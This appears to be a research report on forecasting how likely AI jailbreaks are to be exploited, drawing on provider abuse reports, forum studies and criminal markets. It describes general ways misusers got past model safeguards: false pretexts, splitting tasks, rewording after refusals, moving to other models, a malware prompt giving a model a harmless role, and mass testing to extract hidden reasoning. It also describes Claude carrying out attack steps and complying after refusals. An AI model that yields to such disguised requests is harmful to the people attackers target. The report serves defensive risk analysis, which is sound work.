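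Malicious intent usually shows in a user's whole activity and seldom in a single message, so it makes sense to count accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and recorded 13,873 observations of attack techniques. Counting observations instead of accounts would make the problem look about 17 times larger. Neither count is a total for Claude, because the study included only banned accounts whose activity was known in enough detail.

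Harm matters most, but it is rare and hard to trace to a model. Published incident counts can't stand in for counts of harms. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations", so a jailbreak that produces forbidden text might count even if nobody ever uses the text. Exploitation likelihood is the likelihood of a bypass with malicious intent, and harm can then be estimated separately.

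### How long the flaw is exposed, and to whom

A software flaw stays open for as long as somebody runs an unpatched copy. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. Half of exploited flaws are first attacked within 139 days of publication. A forecaster can usually assume that a software flaw will still be open somewhere at the end of a 30-day window.

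For a hosted AI model, this assumption can fail within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A 30-day forecast for the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, made on release day, would have covered about three days with the original safeguards, 19 days with no access, and eight days with the new classifier, which blocks the technique almost completely.

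Exposure time is the part of the forecast period in which the flaw works on a model that attackers can reach. If malicious uses occur independently at a steady rate of r per day of exposure, the probability of at least one in E days of exposure is

P = 1 − e^(−r × E)

At a hypothetical exploitation rate of 0.05 per day, the probability of exploitation is 78% over 30 days of exposure and 14% over three. Attackers are equally interested in both cases, so a forecast that leaves out exposure would make a flaw the provider fixed quickly look less attractive to them than it is.

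A developer deciding whether a jailbreak needs an emergency fix should ask for the probability of exploitation if the safeguards stay as they are. Otherwise the forecast already assumes the fix being considered, and the developer could mistake the resulting low probability for evidence that the fix is unnecessary. An insurer or regulator may prefer a forecast that includes the provider's likely response. Both forecasts are legitimate, so the forecaster has to say which one applies.

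Counting past flaws that a provider fixed before anyone exploited them as ordinary negatives can understate the chance that an open flaw will be exploited. In an invented example, an analyst planned to follow ten flaws for 30 days each. The provider fixed four after three days, before any exploitation. Of the other six, attackers exploited one on day 10 and one on day 20, and four stayed open and unexploited for the full period. Counting the four fixed flaws as negatives gives a rate of 2 in 10, or 20%. Counting days of exposure up to the first exploitation gives 4 × 3 + 4 × 30 + 10 + 20 = 162 days. Two exploitations in 162 days are about 0.012 per day, which implies a 31% chance of exploitation for a flaw left open for 30 days.

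Statisticians call the four fixed flaws censored observations because the analyst knows that nothing happened in the first three days but not what would have happened later. The calculation assumes that the speed of the fix is unrelated to attackers' interest, which is often false. Providers probably fix the most attractive flaws first, so an estimate based on the remaining flaws may understate how quickly attackers would have exploited the fixed ones. The calculation also treats a flaw as unexploited if the provider failed to notice the exploitation.

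Some jailbreaks stay open for much longer. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply, according to the article he wrote with Gleave. CERT/CC told most of the affected companies about the VU#667211 jailbreaks on 6 March 2025 and published its note seven weeks later. The note reports that various vendors altered their services but doesn't give dates, so nobody can work out the exposure time from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish the figures an exposure calculation needs, which are the time to fix for each model and the frequency and severity of jailbreaks.

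The unit also affects when exposure ends. A classifier that blocks one reported technique ends the model's exposure to that technique, but the model remains exposed to the wider family if a variation gets through. An open-weight model's exposure has no end date.

The population is the set of users, products and places in which the event would count. A provider may define it as all accounts on its own website and programming interface. That leaves out customers of other companies that sell access to the same model, sometimes from different dates. For example, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it later on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that uses a model in its customer-service chatbot needs the probability for that chatbot, which may be far lower than the probability for the whole world. Cyentia found that fewer than 5%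 of exploited software flaws reach more than 10% of organisations.

### Which of EPSS's conditions can AI flaws meet?

Some of the conditions that make EPSS possible fail for AI flaws because of how language models work and how people use them. Others fail because providers keep their records private.

| What EPSS relies on | Problems in principle | Problems from lack of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | Anyone can reword a prompt, so the border of a technique family is a matter of judgement | Providers and catalogues use different categories |
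| Many cases | Families broad enough to collect cases are few | Each provider sees only cases on its own services |
| Observed exploitation | Nobody can monitor private copies of open-weight models | Providers monitor hosted models but publish few cases |
| Plausible negatives | A classifier may miss a technique that nobody has described | Outsiders don't know what a provider looked for and failed to find |
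| Features known before an attack | None: analysts can rate a technique's publicity, breadth and required effort in advance | Researchers and providers keep the details of severe jailbreaks confidential |
| A future that resembles the past | Providers can change safeguards overnight, and other tools catch up with the model | Outsiders often don't learn when a safeguard changed |

For hosted models, data on attacks is missing mostly because providers don't share it. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute detector that monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This gives Anthropic wider coverage of its own system than EPSS's partners have of the internet, though Anthropic still has to infer who is malicious.

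Legal agreements are one obstacle to pooling the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programmes for biological, chemical and nuclear risks forbid participants to disclose their findings without consent. They add that Anthropic's rule covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and they find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows such warnings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share such information, but there are no public figures on how much they share.

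Even with sharing, the future could differ from the past. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks uses a hypothetical example that shows how quickly a rating can become outdated. A jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak rates as severe in December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. An analyst who used old ratings as features in a predictor would need the date of each one.

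### Can anyone number jailbreaks?

Some argue that prompts are too fluid to catalogue. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process because their problems differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities. Jailbreakers also combine techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* has two authors, one of whom helped find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If there were only 20 such techniques (an invented number), they could be combined in threes in 1,140 ways, and a catalogue of combinations would soon be useless.

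The existing catalogues of AI flaws are also small or short on incident data. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open project that gives each entry a unique number. All 40 are from 2022 and 2023. *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for rating the risks of AI systems, lists over 120 vulnerabilities in 29 groups but scores only those with incident data.

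Flaws in model files are easier to catalogue than jailbreaks, which have no file name to search for. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a security database that had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026 for problems such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the file. Each model has a fixed name, so the researchers could search public code for that name and find out who was using the model.

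The techniques behind prompts could still be catalogued, even though the prompts themselves are easy to vary. Attackers can also write endless versions of an exploit program, and the CVE system handles this by numbering the weakness rather than each program. Jailbreak techniques recur across models, as CERT/CC found when nearly the same wording worked on several companies' services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, which suggests that jailbreaks in the same class share something a machine can detect.

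Several groups have already categorized jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* groups techniques into strategies and strategies into categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy designed to help detect jailbreaks. CERT/CC numbers its jailbreak notes in the same series as its notes on flaws in disk-management software.

Anthropic's experience with malicious accounts also supports numbering, within limits. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations to ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's numbered catalogue of attackers' techniques. For example, 574 of the 832 accounts used Claude for technique T1587, developing tools for an attack. These numbers describe what the attackers were doing, but not which jailbreak they used or whether they needed one. ATT&CK also has no number for an AI agent that carries out a series of attack steps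 by itself, which Guru and colleagues consider the mark of the most dangerous cases.

A catalogue of technique families looks feasible, but its categories will be less exact than CVEs. When a vendor fixes a software flaw, the changed code helps to show where one flaw ends and the next begins. A classifier trained on examples of a jailbreak blocks some variations and misses others, so it doesn't show which variations belong to the same family. Two trained reviewers might therefore assign the same jailbreak to different families. Anyone who starts such a catalogue should measure how often reviewers agree before using its counts to calculate rates, and should record a jailbreak that combines techniques as one case with several family numbers.

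### Writing the forecast down

A well-formed forecast fits into one sentence:

*The probability that [event] occurs at least once through [flaw] on [model version and access channel], among [population], between [start date] and [end date], assuming [what happens to the safeguards], is [number], and [person or body] will decide whether it occurred, using [record], by [date].*

For a common event, the forecaster can replace "at least once" with a threshold such as "from at least 50 accounts". For model misbehaviour, the forecaster can define the period by a number of tasks instead of dates.

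A provider with access to its own logs could write the following (all details are invented):

*The probability that someone with malicious intent gets working ransomware code at least once through technique family F-12 on Model A version 3, among all accounts on the provider's own programming interface, between 1 and 30 November 2026, assuming that the safeguards stay as they were on 1 November, is 15%, and the provider's threat-intelligence team will decide whether it occurred, using its account investigations, by 15 December 2026.*

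An outside analyst can't see those investigations and has to forecast something that will become public. The forecast then depends on the reporting probability too, so it can be low even if malicious use is common. Again with invented details:

*The probability that a developer or government agency publishes at least one confirmed case of malicious use of technique family F-12 on any hosted model, among users worldwide, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, assuming that providers change their safeguards as they normally do, is 4%, and a panel of three named researchers will decide whether it occurred, using public reports, by 31 March 2028.*

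## What provider abuse reports and threat-intelligence disclosures show

Some companies that run AI models publish accounts of malicious users they have caught, and security companies describe attackers they have found using AI. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of AI misuse. They give a fairly good picture of who misuses models and why, but much less information on whether those people needed a jailbreak, which matters for estimating how likely attackers are to use a new one.

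### How each company compiles its reports

Anthropic's most recent report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations, scams and biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from automated detection, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Anthropic counts operations and gives most of them a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. One operation may involve a single account or several thousand, so the number of operations does not show how many malicious users there were.

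The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines misuse of Google's Gemini models with evidence from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, so it can include attackers who used another company's model. In one case, criminals had an attack program for a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google's analysts were confident that an AI model had helped to write it, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't believe the model was Gemini, and nobody outside the gang is likely to know what the criminals typed into it.

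Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how attackers use AI at each stage of their work. One example is Jasper Sleet, a group whose members use AI to get hired by companies, keep the job and misuse their access. Microsoft presents its examples as illustrations of broader trends, not as a full list of attackers or techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies, of which four are about covert influence campaigns and most of the others are about scams. The June 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, had ten.

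### A coding sheet for reported cases

These reports are narratives, so to compare cases an analyst has to break each one into the same fields. The sheet below does this for GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

| Field | How to fill it in | Entry for GTG-87001 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor type | State, state-linked, criminal, political or commercial, as far as the publisher attributes the case | Weapons-engineering cell; Anthropic names no state |
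| Aim | What the actor wanted outside the chat | Guided rockets and missiles |
| Model | Product, and version if known | Claude Code; version not given |
| Safeguards bypassed? | Yes, partly, no, or "none reported" | Partly: the safeguards blocked many requests but not all |
| General way | Plain request, false pretext, split tasks, rewording after a refusal, another model, or a purpose-built jailbreak | Split tasks, with the purpose hidden |
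| What the model added | Work that would otherwise have needed other people or tools | The work of a small software team; a test launch apparently failed |
| How detected | The event that started the investigation | Internal investigation into suspected weapons development |

"None reported" is a separate entry from "no" because a publisher may leave out a bypass it knows about. The sheet covers only the safeguards that determine what a model will answer, not access controls such as a ban on users in certain countries, which many actors evade. An operator who hides his location and then makes a plain request has evaded an access control but hasn't used a jailbreak.

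Ten of the twelve coded cases below come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The other two are GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and UNC2814, Google's name for a group linked to China. Anthropic attributes GTG-16005 to Alibaba, a competitor in AI development.

| Case | Actor and aim | Model | Way past the safeguards | What the model added | How detected |
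|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Suspected state-sponsored group; espionage | Claude Code | False pretext and split tasks | Carried out attack steps with little human input | Provider's monitoring |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked group; espionage, mainly against Ukraine | Claude Code | None reported | Ran phishing; rebuilt malware after security products caught it | Not specified |
| GTG-14021 | Chinese local security bodies; surveillance of dissidents | Claude, Claude Code | Rewording after a refusal, in one of three operations | Daily reports; guidance on whom to "control" | Not specified |
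| GTG-30006 | Iranian actor; malware against people in Iran | Claude | Split tasks | Programming and testing | Not specified |
| GTG-87001 | Cell in Yemen; guided weapons | Claude Code | Split tasks, hidden purpose | Software engineering | Internal investigation |
| UNC2814 | Group linked to China; flaws in network devices | Gemini | False pretext | Help with vulnerability research | Not specified |
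| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminals; theft and extortion | Claude | None reported | Found its way around unfamiliar networks and extracted data | Not specified |
| GTG-50029 | One hacktivist; break-ins at European political organisations | Claude | None reported | Attack code; a search engine for stolen personal data | Not specified |
| GTG-15001 | App studio in China; deceptive dating apps | Claude and others | False pretext | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Not specified |
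| GTG-54006 | One person in Bangladesh; fake political news | Claude | None reported | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Internal investigation |
| Chikungunya platform | Reseller serving researchers in blocked countries; work that could make a virus more dangerous | Claude, then other models | Switch to another model | Editing; code for the platform | A biology classifier blocked a request |
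| GTG-16005 | Operators linked to Alibaba; copying Claude's reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Purpose-built prompt | Training data for rival models | Not specified |

GTG-1002 is the best-known case. According to Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure, the operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Guru and colleagues add that the group connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available security-testing tools so that the model could run them itself. The group compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

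### How often did misuse need a jailbreak?

The operators clearly used a prompt built to defeat a particular safeguard in only one of the twelve cases, GTG-16005. The publisher reports no bypass in four others. In the remaining seven, two actors used a false pretext, three split the work into harmless-looking parts (one of these also used a false pretext), one reworded a request after a refusal, and one platform sent requests to another developer's model.

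The number of cases that involve a jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. Google calls the false expert role that UNC2814 used "persona-driven jailbreaking". If every pretext, split task and rewording that gets a forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak, the number rises from one of the twelve cases to seven. For a forecaster, the difference between these definitions matters more than the exact count, because a researcher's report of a complicated new prompt is weak evidence about a risk that consists mostly of people lying about their job. The twelve cases cover a range of actors and methods but are not a random sample, so neither 1 in 12 nor 7 in 12 estimates the rate of jailbreaking.

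Attackers can get a lot of help through plain requests because much of what they want looks like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that malicious users were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. Google's May 2026 tracker similarly reports that attackers, like everyone else, use AI most often for research and troubleshooting. A Russian procurement manager whom Anthropic banned used Claude to find suppliers, draft tender documents and request quotes for goods that can have military uses. Each request was mundane, and the purpose of the work was clear only from the whole series, which included briefings on how to avoid European export controls.

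Safeguards stopped many openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from GTG-30006, but did worse when the actor spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Two Iranian surveillance units met refusals when they asked for profiles and propaganda, but many of their requests for surveillance software went through. This suggests that counting refusals would overstate the protection, since a determined user can often ask for a tool to do the work instead of asking the model to do it.

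Refusals sometimes reduced what an actor got. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he settled for a story with anonymous sources. In a Malaysian election operation, however, the actor negotiated softer wording after each refusal and kept building towards the same capability. Recording such cases only as "safeguards bypassed" omits that the operator in the Central African Republic ended up with something less dangerous.

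Actors also put a lot of effort into getting access to a model, as opposed to getting past its refusals. GTG-50029 used stolen API keys (the passwords that let a company's programs use a model) for a month, which also made the activity look like the owner's. After stealing a victim's keys, the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to using them for their attacks. Google describes organised services that register accounts automatically and exploit free trials. If an attacker can open a new account within a few minutes of a ban, bans do little to lower the likelihood that the same person will try again. The platform in the chikungunya case was working again within days of the ban.

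### When actors do invest in a bypass

The clearest evidence of systematic jailbreaking involves companies trying to copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A record of the stronger model's reasoning is especially valuable for this, so Anthropic hides most of that reasoning from users. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which techniques would extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

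This is a rare case with both a count of the techniques tried and evidence of what happened next. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory used the working ones immediately. It had much to gain, could repeat the request millions of times, and could test thousands of variations automatically. Alibaba's campaign alone reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, by Anthropic's count. A fraudster who needs one convincing letter has much less reason to search for a bypass.

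Malware can also carry a bypass to each device it infects. PROMPTSPY, which targets Android phones, sends Gemini a fixed prompt that gives the model a harmless role to get past its safety filters, then uses the answers to operate the infected phone. Google says it has disabled the actor's resources and found no apps containing the malware in its app store. If the malware had spread, the same simple pretext would have produced a malicious use on each infected phone. An analyst would have to decide in advance whether to count that as one exploitation or thousands.

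Microsoft has seen other attackers reword requests and chain instructions over several exchanges to get restricted answers, but it gives no figures for how many tried or succeeded. Google (2026) wrote in February that it had seen advanced state-type hacking groups use AI to gather information, write phishing messages and develop malware, but had not seen them attack leading models directly.

### Models with weaker safeguards

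Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards. This might mean that the strict safeguards work, that attackers were satisfied with the weaker models, or that investigators had not yet found other misuse of Fable and Mythos.

The period was also short. Fable 5's suspension in June left at most about two months of exposure before the report's coverage ended in August, so the absence of published cases is weak evidence about what attackers would do with a Fable 5 jailbreak over a year.

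A biological case shows more directly how users turn to alternatives when safeguards block them. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, first Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards limited what the researcher gained from the misuse but did not end it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm, so coding them as attackers would go beyond the evidence.

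The platform in the chikungunya case automated the same choice. Its developers first used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They later ran a pre-release test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers described to it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Many actors already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement of the February report, describes a Chinese influence operator that used more than one. The dating-app studio used different developers' models for conversations, suggested replies and pictures. Someone with accounts at several providers can easily move a refused request to another model. A new jailbreak for a strict model is then worth the trouble only if that model can do something the permissive ones cannot.

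Provider reports reveal the least about misuse of models that run on private machines. For example, Anthropic reported a Malian surveillance system, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, that runs entirely on local models. Anthropic discovered it only because the consultant who built it used Claude for software engineering, and banning him had no effect on the finished system.

### Studies that go beyond single cases

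In 2024 Google DeepMind published a taxonomy of generative AI misuse based on about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of them, such as imitations of real people, relied on easily available capabilities and required little technical skill. Few were sophisticated attacks on a model. The study drew on press reports, so it favoured misuse that journalists could see, such as a fake video, over a private conversation about malware. The incidents also predate today's agents, which can carry out a break-in over several hours.

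Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 banned accounts is larger and relies on the provider's own records. They matched the accounts to attack techniques and gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts rather than multiplying them so that an account with a dangerous program but no known victim would still get attention. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% likelihood of exploitation.

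The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are using Claude for more dangerous work, although they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Counting techniques would not have identified the most dangerous group, GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude chained the techniques together by itself.

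The most common category of activity was "defense evasion", found in 84.4% of accounts. This means hiding malware and activity from the victim's security software, not getting past Claude's safeguards. Guru and colleagues don't publish how many of the 832 accounts used a jailbreak. If Anthropic recorded the general method each account used to get past the safeguards, as in the coding sheet, it could answer the question with hundreds of cases without publishing any prompts.

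### Which way the reports mislead

The reports generally count cases without giving a total to compare them with. Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts are a subset of an undisclosed total, and Anthropic's September report doesn't give the total number of malicious operations found. One exception is a 30-day sweep of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without totals, readers tend to judge likelihood by how memorable the cases are, which pushes estimates up, but an analyst who treats the published cases as all cases will underestimate it.

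Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This selection lowers the apparent amount of misuse, because routine fraud gets no case study, and raises the apparent share of skilled or unusual operations. It probably raises the apparent share of jailbreaks too, because companies are more likely to report an inventive bypass than a plain request, though many people copying an old jailbreak from a forum may not appear at all. Misuse at companies that publish no reports is not counted.

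Investigators catch careless people more easily. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic considers open malicious intent a sign of limited sophistication, at least in biology, because skilled actors keep their requests plausible. The reports therefore undercount misuse and make undisguised requests look more common than they are, since the best disguises go undetected. However, the reports may overstate the share of misuse that involves a well-known family of jailbreaks, because a classifier that recognises the wording will flag its users but miss people whose requests look ordinary.

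Some users also have an arrangement, meant for confidential data, under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. The researchers on the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through partners with such an arrangement after Anthropic banned the associated accounts. Investigators can't read those conversations later, so this misuse is missing from any count based on stored logs.

A ban can end an investigation before anyone knows what the account was for. Anthropic stopped an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance product at its pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages had been used on real people. With influence operations, Anthropic often sees the preparation but loses track of the material once someone publishes it elsewhere. Early bans therefore lower the count of completed harms, as does fixing a flaw before attackers reach it. Bans can also inflate the count of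 malicious users if an analyst treats every ban as proof of misuse. For example, Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers in its biological cases for using Claude from unsupported regions.

Publishers withhold details to avoid teaching others how to repeat the abuse. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries, agents and techniques in its biological cases. Reports describe bypasses in general terms, if at all, so some of the four cases marked "none reported" in the table may have involved a jailbreak. This lowers the apparent share of cases that involve jailbreaks. Without these details, outsiders usually can't match a case to a technique family, so the public count for nearly every known jailbreak is zero, regardless of how many people use it.

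All four companies have commercial reasons to present these cases in certain ways. Google and Microsoft sell security services, and alarming cases help to sell them. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that the only safe way to offer such capabilities is through programmes for approved users. It benefits if governments and customers see its models as powerful and its safeguards as careful. These incentives probably lead the companies to exaggerate how much the model added. Embarrassment discourages disclosure, because every published bypass is a failure of the company's own product. Anthropic still admitted that Claude gave in after one refusal in the GTG-14021 case and complied over many sessions in a related operation.

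Outside evidence can correct some of this. Microsoft had separately published the method that GTG-20006 used to infect hotel guests, and journalists had described the surveillance company's product in 2023. Both sources support Anthropic's account of what the groups were doing, but neither could confirm what the operators asked Claude or how it responded, because only Anthropic has those records.

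## What jailbreak communities, markets and decoys show

Researchers outside the AI companies can't read the providers' logs, but they can watch the places where people share jailbreaks, sell access to models and probe the servers that run them. Signals from these places are easy to misread. A Reddit post shows only that somebody wanted to share a prompt, an advertisement on a criminal forum that a seller hopes for buyers, and a bug bounty report that a researcher hopes for a reward. An analyst needs to know who produces a signal and how often those people intend harm before using it in a forecast.

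### Who posts jailbreaks, and why

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreaks that people share online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat groups and websites for sharing prompts. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the tags that users had given their own posts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another. The count therefore reflects what users called a jailbreak, and the study didn't measure how often people used these prompts or for what.

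Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that amateurs do most of the sharing. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 in three Discord groups over 250 days. These 28 accounts probably matter more to the supply of working jailbreaks than the others do, but posting for a long time isn't evidence of a criminal purpose.

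Many of the posted prompts were not general-purpose jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, relabelled prompts from Shen's published data to train a detector. Of the 2,674 prompts left after removing duplicates, only about 900, or a third, were confirmed universal jailbreaks. The team discarded 1,036 as role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw explicit content out of a model, and all of these came from one website, FlowGPT. In Shen's data, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts from September 2023 onwards, so part of the apparent move of jailbreaking to new platforms may be people sharing erotic fiction prompts.

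Motives were similarly mixed in *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a Korean collection of 609 test prompts built from social chatbot conversations that users had posted on a forum themselves. The users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, and some made sexual advances.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had first refused. Fun, testing the limits and looking for information were about equally common reasons. The question was broad enough to include someone who asked again more politely, and few people would admit a criminal motive in a survey, so the result is weak evidence of how many attackers there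 are. But it does show that many harmless users also try to get round refusals, which makes attackers harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250,000 of a provider's million weekly users have tried to get round a refusal and that one in a thousand of those has malicious intent. The provider would have to examine 1,000 of these accounts, on average, to find each of the 250 attackers.

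Estimates of how common jailbreaking is in ordinary use depend heavily on the definition. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analysed 2.2 million public conversations, some of them from testing events at a hacker convention. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's text as toxic, and as a success if the answer was toxic too. About 5% of conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded. The attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, which suggests that most people who make them are not specialists. However, this definition would count an insult that the model answers with another insult as a successful jailbreak, and a politely worded request for a fraudulent email as normal.

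Piet and colleagues looked for general-purpose jailbreaks in one of the same sources, a public chatbot whose users had agreed to share their conversations. They found 54 among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.3%. They checked by hand only the prompts that led a test model to produce harmful text, so they probably missed some. Neither the 5% nor the 0.3% is a rate of malicious use.

### How long posted prompts last

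Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call communities. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters averaged two sources, two accounts and a duration of 42 days, while the larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, and that the rest soon disappear. This is plausible, but part of the difference in duration arises because it is measured from a cluster's first post to its last, and that span tends to be longer for clusters with more posts.

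Five of the long-lived prompts got forbidden answers at least 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Rewording 10% of the text in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, so the update blocked particular wordings more reliably than the techniques behind them.

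Piet and colleagues found that the wording of jailbreaks changes slowly. A detector trained on jailbreaks from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. But most of their timeline is simulated. The researchers took archived vote counts for 76 prompts on the website JailbreakChat and assumed that users pick either the most popular prompts or those gaining votes fastest. Nobody observed which prompts people used on a given day.

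These figures describe 2023, and jailbreaks for leading models now seem to stop working much sooner. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines discussions on cybercrime forums. Since late 2024, forum members have complained that working methods are hard to find and usually last between a few days and a week. Many have turned to jailbreaks for open models that run on their own machines, which no provider can update. Those models are slower and generally less capable, but the jailbreaks keep working.

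### Criminal markets for models and accounts

Forums where people discuss fraud and hacking are closer to malicious use than a public prompt website is. Hughes and colleagues used an archive of more than 100 million posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added threads up to July 2026.

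Hughes and colleagues paid particular attention to chatbots marketed to criminals as having no restrictions, which sellers call dark AI. WormGPT is the best known. The press and security companies covered these products heavily, but forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully, either to learn hacking or to write working tools. No period they plotted had more than 25 threads mentioning WormGPT. Interest in these products has fallen since early 2024, and forum discussion has largely shifted to jailbreaking mainstream models.

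Sellers often add little to a model that buyers could get elsewhere. People claiming to be the developers of one widely reported product withdrew it, complained about the media coverage, and wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, an open model that anyone could download. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for AI-related keywords between November 2022 and October 2023 and found 13,353 listings, of which 25 advertised criminal services based on language models. According to Hughes and colleagues, the study examined 212 services in all, which ran on only eight underlying models. Counting each product as a separate capability would overstate the supply many times over.

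Some members of underground forums build their own tools instead of buying jailbroken services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which covers 16,106 listings from three such forums, describes members who teach others to do this using open models that don't refuse requests. One shared the code for a home-made chatbot called DarkGPT. Free substitutes like this limit what anyone will pay for a jailbroken service.

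Prices could in principle measure how well safeguards work. In 2023 one forum member sold fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, since a seller can charge for the work only while ordinary users find it hard to do themselves. A falling price might mean weaker safeguards. But it might instead reflect better open models or more sellers, so an analyst would need to compare the price with that of a similar service that doesn't depend on a closed model.

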